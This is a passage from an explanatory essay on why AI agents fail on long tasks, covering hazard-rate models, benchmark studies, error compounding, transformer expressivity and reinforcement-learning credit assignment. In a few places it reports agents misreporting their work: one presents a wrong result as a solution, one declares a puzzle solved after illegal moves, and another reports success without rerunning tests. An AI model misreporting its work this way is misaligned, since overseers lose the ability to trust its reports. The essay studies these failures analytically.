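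Under a constant hazard, an agent that had worked successfully for six hours would be as likely to fail in the next minute as one that had just started, which would be odd for a system that reasons. Ord took the fit of the constant-hazard model as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict. People succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant rate would mean about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%.

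Gus Hamilton then tested the constant rate by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change over time:

S(t) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

The shape parameter k is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, above 1 if it rises and below 1 if it falls. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model. He accepts that he was probably wrong to treat the rate as constant.

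Ord gives k as about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for humans. *On Economics of ASI Agents*, which also builds on Hamilton's work, gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, so 0.6 is best treated as the low end. k changed little over the years. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard rates were lower throughout a task. If that holds, developers have made agents fail less often without changing how the risk of failure develops over a task.

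The estimates for single models are noisy, though. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be closer to the human value. Instead, the fit gave it an ordinary k and a hazard level close to the human one, which puzzled him.

### A 12-hour horizon at higher success rates

These curves agree fairly well near the 50% horizon, where there are plenty of data, and disagree elsewhere. For either hazard model, the horizon at success rate p is

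Tₚ = T₅₀ × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a constant hazard, its 80% horizon is 12 × 0.322 hours, or about 3 hours 50 minutes. Its 99% horizon is 12 × 0.0145 hours, or about 10 minutes. With k = 0.6, the multipliers fall to 0.151 for the 80% horizon and 0.00086 for the 99% horizon.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope of its logistic curve at roughly 0.6, which means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%.

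| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 50 min | 10 min | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 50 min | 37 seconds | 20% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 3.6 min | 23% |

Because all three curves pass through 50% at 12 hours, a hazard that declines over time raises success rates on tasks longer than that and lowers them on shorter ones, where more of the failures now fall. With k = 0.6, 14% of attempts fail on a one-hour task, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. But an agent that has completed 12 hours of work has a 70% chance of completing another 12, compared with 50% under a constant hazard. The declining hazard is therefore better for a company that wants occasional successes on very long projects, but worse for one that needs near-certainty on short jobs.

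The 99% figures are extrapolations, not measurements. If k were 0.9, the top of the reported range, the 99% horizon would be six and a half minutes instead of 37 seconds. With the human value of 0.37, it would be about half a second, which is an absurd description of how people work.

According to Ord, the logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but the difference is too small to settle which is right. He reports a 20-fold gap between the two fitted curves' 99% horizons. The gap in the table is about sixfold because the table uses rounded averages from separate analyses. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

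More data on short tasks would help, but it would take a lot. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 37% chance of passing a hundred independent attempts without a failure, so a hundred attempts cannot reliably distinguish it from a nearly perfect agent. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, for which reliable human times are hard to obtain, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

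### Early mistakes or impossible tasks

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a declining hazard even if agents never recovered from their mistakes, so the decline alone doesn't show that they recover. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. In the first hour, 27.5% of all attempts fail. By the sixth hour, most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed, so those still running are mostly at easy tasks. Their failure rate is below 7%, a drop of three quarters, even though the hourly chance of failure on each task stayed the same.

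Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. The same applies to the human curve, which combines people of different abilities. Epoch AI adds that many human failures occurred because people lacked expertise or gave up, which METR's payments encouraged by rewarding people for moving on to other tasks. The difference between 0.37 and 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that people are better at correcting themselves.

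METR's data suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on the particular task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, near GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at each task would have given mixed results on 97% of tasks. Random slips can therefore explain only part of the failures, and GPT-5 apparently could not do many of the tasks at all.

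OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours. With a constant hazard, roughly doubling the length to four to eight hours would cut success to about 21%. OpenAI reported 35%, although selective delegation may have inflated that figure. Success varied more with the type of work than with this doubling of length. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, but in 25% when they wrote code for running models.

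The time a task takes a person may not be a good measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely changed between two and 30 minutes, and the relation was close to a straight line elsewhere. If errors accumulated steadily with human time, a 30-minute task would offer 15 times as many chances to fail as a two-minute task and should be noticeably harder.

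The hazard models use only whether an attempt succeeded and how long the task would take a person. They estimate the risk of failure in the sixth hour by comparing six-hour tasks with five-hour tasks, which are different tasks and may differ in difficulty. To separate the effect of accumulated mistakes from that of difficulty, researchers would have to record when each attempt first went wrong and whether the agent recovered.

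### Khanal and colleagues' test

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) introduces a benchmark built to vary task length, with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. There are 33 tasks for each combination of field and length. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. In the basic scaffold, the average success rate fell at first as tasks got longer, then levelled off.

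| Estimated human time | Average success | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 47.5% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 84.8% | 22.2% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 34.3% |

The effect of task length depended heavily on the field. The average share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes required only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length required 15 to 25.

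Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than (1 − e)ⁿ predicts, but their data do not support this as a general rule. They treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as about four times as long for an agent as tasks of up to five minutes. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shorter tasks, so the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on the longer ones, and it scored only 22.2%. However, eight of the ten models did better than the formula predicts. The gap is much larger if length is measured by how long the tasks take a person. The longest tasks are then at least 24 times as long as the shortest, so a constant hazard would bring DeepSeek V3 from 92.9% down to 17% at most, but it scored 79.8%.

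If a single error is enough to ruin a task, correlated errors make long tasks fail less often. For a given average error rate, clustering the errors in the same attempts leaves more attempts with none. Their explanation is therefore also flawed, because they argue that correlation makes long tasks fail more often, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. Persistent confusion matters when agents could otherwise have recovered from their errors, but in that case the formula was the wrong baseline.

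Another of their results suggests that the long tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air completed no subtasks in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% of its runs on the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors. A simpler explanation is that the first subtask of a large software project is harder than the first subtask of a five-minute fix.

They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. They found them in 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, although these were among the best models, and suggested that stronger models try more ambitious strategies. Their detector flags a meltdown only when an agent uses at least four different tools within five calls. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, runs a test and edits the code would be flagged even if it was working sensibly. The detector would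 also miss an agent that repeats the same call, although repetition is one of the behaviours they set out to detect.

Several features of the test could have made the models look worse on long tasks than they are. The software stopped runs that used too many steps or more than 120,000 input tokens, and it cut off long tool results. These limits are more likely to affect long tasks. The human times were mostly estimates, the test didn't include the leading commercial models, and both Qwen3 models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

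The paper recommends splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. Errors still compound, because the agent has to succeed on every part. At 92.9% per part, it would complete ten parts in a row only 48% of the time. The gain comes from checking each part and redoing any that failed, which requires a way to recognise failure.

### From 50% to 99%

Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so the 50% horizon has to double 6.1 times before the agent is 99% reliable on tasks where it is now 50% reliable. The number of doublings is 7.7 for the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 and 10.2 for a Weibull shape of 0.6. Epoch AI's rough estimate of a hundredfold gap between the two horizons is equivalent to 6.6 doublings.

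If the horizon doubles every four months, that means about two years under a constant hazard and almost three and a half with the Weibull. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it means three and a half to six years. Each further tenfold cut in failures, such as from 99% to 99.9% reliability, takes another 3.3 doublings under a constant hazard and 5.5 with the Weibull.

Such figures are easy to calculate but very hard to check. If an agent completed 12-hour tasks 99% of the time, its 50% horizon would be about 830 hours (five months of full-time work) under a constant hazard, and about 14,000 hours (seven years) under the Weibull model. METR's January set of tasks can't test either figure, because it stops being informative at 16 hours.

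The conversion assumes that the horizons at every success rate grow proportionally. METR expects this because the trends at 50% and 80% have been similar, and k has stayed stable over several years of models, which supports the assumption. A single model can still depart from the pattern, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with a strong 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon.

It also assumes that later doublings will come as quickly as earlier ones. Fithian's result makes this doubtful, since going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the past growth in horizons may have come from crossing a range in which longer tasks were hardly any harder. But Fithian found no such range at longer durations, so his result gives no reason to expect progress to slow further.

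Finally, all three curves approach 100% success as tasks get shorter, but some failures may have nothing to do with length. If an agent misreads its instructions in 2% of tasks, however short they are, its success rate never reaches 99%, so it has no 99% horizon. Improvements that lengthen its horizons at lower success rates would help only if they also made the misreadings rarer.

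## What larger models and longer reasoning add

Developers can use more computation for each of an agent's decisions in two ways. They can run a larger model, which computes more for every token it reads or writes, or they can have the existing model reason longer, writing more tokens before it acts. The two methods remove different errors, although people often call both "scaling".

### Fixed depth and written steps

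A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, 70 in Xiaomi's larger model. Each layer can process all the tokens at once, but it needs the output of the layer before it, so the model performs 70 sequential steps before producing the next token. A wider network does more computation in each step and a deeper one has more steps, but the number of steps per token is the same for hard and easy questions.

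Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and the model must work out the final order from a list of the swaps. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Longer lists need more rounds, so a network with a fixed number of layers fails on a long enough list. If the model instead writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each new line requires only the previous line and the next swap. The written line carries the result of the last layer back to the first, so the model can continue as long as it has room to write.

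*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves how much chain of thought adds to a transformer's expressive power for an input of n tokens.

| Reasoning tokens | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, which excludes the cups |
| About log n | 10 | Slightly more at best, and still not whether a route connects two points on a map of one-way streets |
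| About n | 1,000 | Any procedure with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route connects two points on that map |
| Any fixed power of n | – | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the first two rows rest on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

The central theorem is that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem in t steps, some transformer can solve it with about t reasoning tokens. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote on its tape and which way it moved. Attention then adds up the moves to find the current position and looks up what the machine last wrote there. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, adds that with unlimited reasoning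 a transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

Limited depth is therefore not enough reason to replace the transformer. But the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed them by hand, for a network with idealised attention and a slightly altered design, and they acknowledge that training might not find them. Their network also never makes a mistake, whereas a real model can make one at any step, so a longer chain is more likely to contain an error.

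The depth limit can also be far beyond what agents need in practice. In principle, a 70-layer network has enough rounds for much longer lists of swaps than an agent is likely to encounter. When a model that answers immediately fails on a short list, the cause is more likely to be its training than its depth.

### Execution with a ready-made plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how long real models can keep carrying out a series of easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. Because the words specified each step and the dictionary supplied every fact, the test isolated execution from planning and knowledge.

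The paper also turns the compounding formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and permanent, the number of steps it completes with 50% success is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, H, the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without an error, is 69 at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. On a benchmark of single steps, this tenfold increase would appear as a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. Progress on long tasks can therefore be rapid even as gains on short tests shrink.

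Sinha and colleagues first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns. The task requires no outside knowledge, so size apparently helped by making models more reliable at repeating the same simple step. Asking a smaller model several times and taking a majority vote helped only marginally.

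Errors became more frequent as the run went on. At a constant error rate, 50% success after 15 turns would mean a mistake in about 4.5% of turns, yet the first turn was nearly perfect. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone hurt them. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. But errors in the history made these large models less accurate too, and the more errors it contained, the worse they did.

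Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. If so, there is no reason to expect a larger model to be immune, because it is better at finding the most likely continuation.

Trained reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Prompting a model to write a chain of thought was not enough. The cause may be that reinforcement learning pushed the reasoning models towards correct answers and away from likely continuations, or that the software deleted their earlier reasoning, so each turn began afresh. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In another test, Gemma 3 12B did better when it saw only the last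 few turns, which suggests that a shorter history helps. Dropping older turns works for a running total, because the model needs only the latest total, but a coding agent may need something it read two hundred steps earlier.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single reply. Without it, none of the models tested, including Kimi K2 with its trillion weights, could reliably handle more than six words at once. With it, GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Sinha and colleagues point out that a circuit of fixed depth can add up a list of numbers, so the models could in theory have learned to do the task in one pass, and limited depth doesn't explain why they failed without reasoning.

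Keeping a running total differs greatly from an agent's usual work, and the measure gives no credit for correcting a mistake. The researchers therefore also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household game ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because an agent that never understood its task may also repeat the same mistake.

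### Mistakes that stay in the context

Experiments from 2026 cast doubt on how far reasoning fixes the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with one or two failed attempts, and told them to check each attempt before writing their own solution. The table gives accuracy on 13 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 tries per problem.

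| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

Telling the models that the earlier attempt was wrong did not restore their accuracy. On an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions were still structured like the wrong one. GPT-OSS-20B's answers got worse each time it revised them, although a majority vote over independent attempts kept improving.

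The two experiments are compatible. In the dictionary test, the wrong answers came from earlier turns and had little effect on the reasoning models. Cheng and colleagues used wrong answers to the same question the models had to answer, and told the models to read them. An agent whose first bug fix has failed is in a similar position, because the failed fix is in its context. The strongest models lost only a few points, which is hard to distinguish from no loss with 13 problems. They differ from the weaker models in training as well as size, so we can't attribute the improvement to scale alone.

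One wrong value can also make later values wrong even if the model makes no further mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number, adding one correctly each time. When a reminder of the true count preceded each message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. Irrelevant text before each record made the count fail in every run, but had little or no measurable effect on how the model handled the record itself.

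*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, in which a model computed MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that compounding errors rule out such runs. The system repeated individual arithmetic operations and compared the answers. Serval notes that this model lost track of the round number, which it had to infer, whereas his own model wrote down its count at every step.

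### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A few months before the dictionary experiment, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may stay with whom.

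On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although most of their 64,000-token allowance was unused. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

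In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on unsolvable puzzles. This error invalidates the larger River Crossing results, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

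Lawsen's objection to the Tower of Hanoi results is weaker. At ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 discs, yet most models failed before nine. Eight discs take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they cut their answers short, as some wrote in their outputs. When asked for a program that solves 15 discs, models nearly always wrote a correct one in a small number of trials. But that program is in many textbooks, and writing it doesn't show that a model can carry out 255 moves.

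*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) attributes reasoning models' failures on puzzles to a lack of tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. When it could run code, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first plan was wrong, but it found the error by simulating the plan and switched to another. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tools but ran a wrong plan and presented the result as a solution. These are individual cases, but they suggest that a tool helps most when the model uses it to check its plan.

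Khan and colleagues also argue that small errors compounding over many moves could explain the collapse. A model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 discs only 44% of the time. But a constant error rate fits the actual results poorly. At a constant rate, a model that solved eight discs 1% of the time would make errors on about 1.8% of moves and solve five discs only 57% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five discs almost every time and eight discs almost never. It must have made more errors per move on larger puzzles or stopped working through them properly.

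*BeyondBench* (2025) documents such a failure in a small model, Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning. On a seven-disc puzzle, which takes 127 moves, the model made an illegal move at step 23, listed invalid moves for another 40 steps, and then wrote that all the discs were in place. GPT-5 executed 2,176 dictionary steps, also without tools, so the lengths at which the Apple study's models collapsed were not a limit for all models. The models of early 2025 did collapse, but this is better evidence of unreliable execution than of a fixed limit on reasoning.

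### Sikka and Sikka's complexity argument

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that training can't remove a limit on what transformers can compute. A transformer that reads N tokens performs roughly N² × d operations regardless of what the tokens say, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. In their measurements, the small model Llama 3.2 3B performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. A 1965 theorem states that some problems can't be solved if computing time grows at a given rate, but can be if it grows faster. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model, or an agent built on one, must go wrong on tasks that need n³ steps or more, and that a second agent couldn't check the answer either.

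The premise is sound for a single token. But a model that writes many tokens runs the network many times, and by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem such models can solve any polynomial-time problem with enough reasoning tokens, including problems that take n³ steps. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each run of the network is still limited and one step of the task may need more computation than a run allows. They leave a rigorous analysis for later. Written reasoning can divide the work into steps small enough for one run, and by the theorem such a division exists for every polynomial-time problem.

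They also object, reasonably, that reasoning budgets are too small. If n is 1,000, n³ is a billion steps, a thousand times as many as fit in the Xiaomi models' context window. But that limit comes from the budget, and not every cubic problem reaches it. Multiplying two n × n matrices, one of their own examples, takes about n³ steps. The matrices take up at least 2n² tokens of the prompt, so if N is the prompt's length, N² is at least 4n⁴. That is more than n³, so the task falls within their bound.

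Tools remove most of the remaining difficulty. The model only has to write a short program and read the result, because an ordinary computer can carry out a billion simple steps in seconds. Sikka and Sikka give the shortest route through 20 cities as an example of an uncheckable answer, with about 10¹⁷ routes to compare. Dynamic programming, a textbook method, needs roughly 400 million steps. That method is infeasible for several hundred cities, but every computer and human planner faces the same difficulty. Sikka and Sikka also accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone.

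*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) had already urged caution about drawing practical conclusions from impossibility theorems of this kind. Such theorems prove that failures exist but don't show how often an agent would encounter them. Sikka and Sikka argue for a limit on what a model can do in a short reply without tools, but few people propose to rely on an agent that works that way.

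### The price of more computation

Training a network with ten times the active weights on ten times as much text takes about a hundred times the computation. Xiaomi's larger 2026 model has about as many weights as Kimi K2 had in 2025, so at least one current developer has not gone beyond the previous year's size. The leading American companies generally don't publish such figures for their main models, so outsiders can't easily judge how far they are still scaling pretraining.

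Longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the agent. Without counting attention, producing a token takes about two operations per active weight, or 84 billion operations for Xiaomi's larger model. An attempt of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations. Full attention adds operations that grow with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the number added.

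Reasoning also takes time, because the model writes tokens one after another, and it takes up space in the context window. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each of 200 tool calls produces 400,000 tokens. Writing them would take more than an hour at 100 tokens per second, and they would fill 40% of a million-token context window if the scaffold kept them all. Sinha and colleagues ran into the context limit when they told models to recheck the whole running total at every turn. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

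Some of this effort is wasted. Shojaee and colleagues found that, on easy puzzles, reasoning models often reached the right answer early and then kept exploring wrong ones. Developers would rather reserve long reasoning for hard decisions, but that requires a way to recognise which decisions are hard.

### Errors that more computation leaves in place

More computation helps most with slips, where a model fails at a step it can usually do. Larger models slip less often and handle long histories better, while reasoning breaks up decisions that are too complex for one pass. But more computation doesn't guarantee similar behaviour from run to run. In the Princeton study, larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

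Other errors come from wrong or missing information rather than too little computation. Suppose an agent mistakenly uses last month's exchange rate to convert 400 invoices into pounds. It could multiply correctly and still get every amount wrong, like Serval's model when it counted from a number that was 10 too high. Longer reasoning would help only if something in the context revealed the mistake, such as a date beside the rate. If the client never said which month's rate to use, the agent has to ask.

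Bad plans are a harder case, because more reasoning sometimes fixes them. o4-mini abandoned its wrong boat plan after a simulation showed that the plan broke the rules. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues gave a six-day research project kept their weak experimental designs, even though they had a referee's criticisms and plenty of unspent budget. No program can show conclusively that a research design is flawed, the way a simulation can for a boat plan.

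## Reinforcement learning on whole tasks

Longer reasoning doesn't change a model's weights, so an agent that tends to report success without rerunning the test will keep that tendency. Reinforcement learning can remove it by making the choices in successful attempts more probable. On long tasks, though, each attempt takes a lot of compute and teaches the model very little.

*Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent receives a single reward of 1 or 0 for an attempt of many turns, after the final answer. Until then, the agent can base its actions only on the history of the attempt, such as the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run while repairing the shop program.

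If an agent opens six files, edits two and passes the test, the final reward doesn't show which of those steps made success more or less likely. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. *TRACE* (2026) attributes it to using one final reward for a long series of different decisions.

The reward also contains very little information, whereas pretraining provides a correction at every token. Xiaomi's model made about 25,000 long attempts in each training step. If every reward was 1 or 0, the team got at most 25,000 bits of feedback per step from more than 2.5 billion tokens.

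### Learning from groups of attempts

Much of today's agent training uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, or a close relative of it. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt i, which earned reward Rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token the model wrote in that attempt more probable if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. A larger advantage, positive or negative, causes a larger change, up to a limit on how far one update can move any probability.

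If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
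| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens often on hard tasks. At a 1% success rate, a group of eight contains a success only about 8% of the time. Larger groups help but take more compute. At the same success rate, a group of 64 contains a success about 47% of the time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a model from Nvidia, describes training on software tasks with 64 attempts per task and up to 200 turns per attempt.

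The same arithmetic applies to tasks the model has almost mastered, which matter most for reliability. At a 99% success rate, only 8% of groups of eight contain a failure. At 99.9%, fewer than 1% do. A single failure in a group counts heavily, with an advantage of −2.65, but at the 99.9% rate the developer has to run about 1,000 attempts to find one.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences when the reward measures more than success. Suppose all eight attempts pass the tests, but four score 0.01 more for style. The standard deviation is then 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the attempts had failed. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model the company trained for its coding tool, gives this as the reason for leaving out the division.

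### Credit for single steps

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not it helped. In a successful attempt, the tokens that opened the wrong file are therefore rewarded as much as the tokens that fixed the bug. But agents also open wrong files in failed attempts, so over thousands of attempts the rewards and penalties for doing so roughly cancel. Rerunning the test is more common in successful attempts, so it is reinforced overall. Longer tasks contain more irrelevant steps that receive the same reward as the useful ones, so it takes more attempts for the useful steps to stand out.

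PPO, an older method, trains a second network called a critic to estimate how well an attempt is going at each point. A step gets credit if it raises the estimate. This helps only if the estimates are accurate, which is hard to achieve when luck plays a large part in the outcome.

Another approach compares different actions that the agent took in the same situation. If several attempts reach the same page of a shopping site, the software can check whether opening the size menu led to better results than pressing "buy". But if the agent tried an action in only one attempt, and that attempt happened to succeed, the action gets far too much credit. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes unstable training to such lucky actions and proposes giving less weight to evidence from few attempts. This raised the success rate of a model with 1.5 billion weights by 5.2 percentage points on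 the household game ALFWorld and by 7.3 on the shopping benchmark WebShop, compared with an earlier step-by-step method. The approach needs situations that recur across attempts, which are presumably much rarer in a large codebase than in a simulated shop.

Developers can also start the agent closer to the end of the task. Suppose a task has ten stages and the agent gets through each one 63% of the time, so it completes the whole task 1% of the time. If it starts at the last stage, it succeeds 63% of the time, and nearly every group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures. It can then practise from earlier and earlier stages. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) builds on this idea with a "reverse-to-forward curriculum".

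One advantage of a single reward for the whole attempt is that it also covers how the model manages its own history. Cursor's model writes a summary when its context fills up and continues from it, and the final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions. Attempts tend to fail when a summary omits something important, so training makes such summaries less likely. Cursor reports that this consistently reduced errors compared with prompting a model to compact its history. Kirgis and colleagues had attributed part of their research agents' drift from plans and instructions to compaction. If Cursor's result holds elsewhere, training can remove some of that drift without a new architecture.

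### When training collapses

Training can also make an agent worse. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on four tasks: a choice between two gambles, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a walk across a slippery frozen lake, and WebShop. Attempts lasted at most five turns. On the gambles and Sokoban, success rose and then collapsed. The models reasoned in varied ways early in training but later repeated the same phrases and made the same choices, a pattern the team named the Echo Trap.

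Some warning signs came well before the collapse. In PPO training on the frozen lake task, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward held up until about step 90. The size of the updates then spiked, and recovery was unlikely after such a spike.

Training only on tasks whose attempts had mixed results helped most. On the frozen lake with PPO, dropping the quarter of tasks with the least varied results delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and dropping half prevented it. Removing the penalty for departing from the original model and letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster also helped.

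In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) explain why mixed results matter so much. Standard training combines the reward with terms that keep the model close to its starting point and keep its outputs varied. These terms influence the model equally strongly on every task. When all attempts at a task earn about the same reward, the reward has little influence, so the other terms dominate and the model drifts towards fluent reasoning that would fit any task. To test this, the team sorted tasks by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate model on each quarter. Performance fell steadily from the quarter with the most varied rewards to the quarter with the least varied.

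Filtering out the uninformative tasks raised a 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and its average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The benefit disappeared in the lake task when the lake was so slippery that rewards varied mostly because of luck.

Both studies used small models and short games. In *RAGEN*, training on WebShop didn't collapse even with the original method, possibly because the model was already fairly good at shopping. The collapses are poor evidence of a limit on what reinforcement learning can do, since changes to the training method delayed or prevented them.

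More troubling, the models learned to reason less. On Sokoban, their reasoning shrank from about 307 tokens per response to 90 over 200 training steps, and models trained without any reasoning did almost as well. The reward depended only on success, so an attempt that misdescribed the board but happened to find the right moves got the same reward as one that also described the board correctly. An agent trained this way may succeed for reasons that won't apply to the next task.

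### Returns to more training

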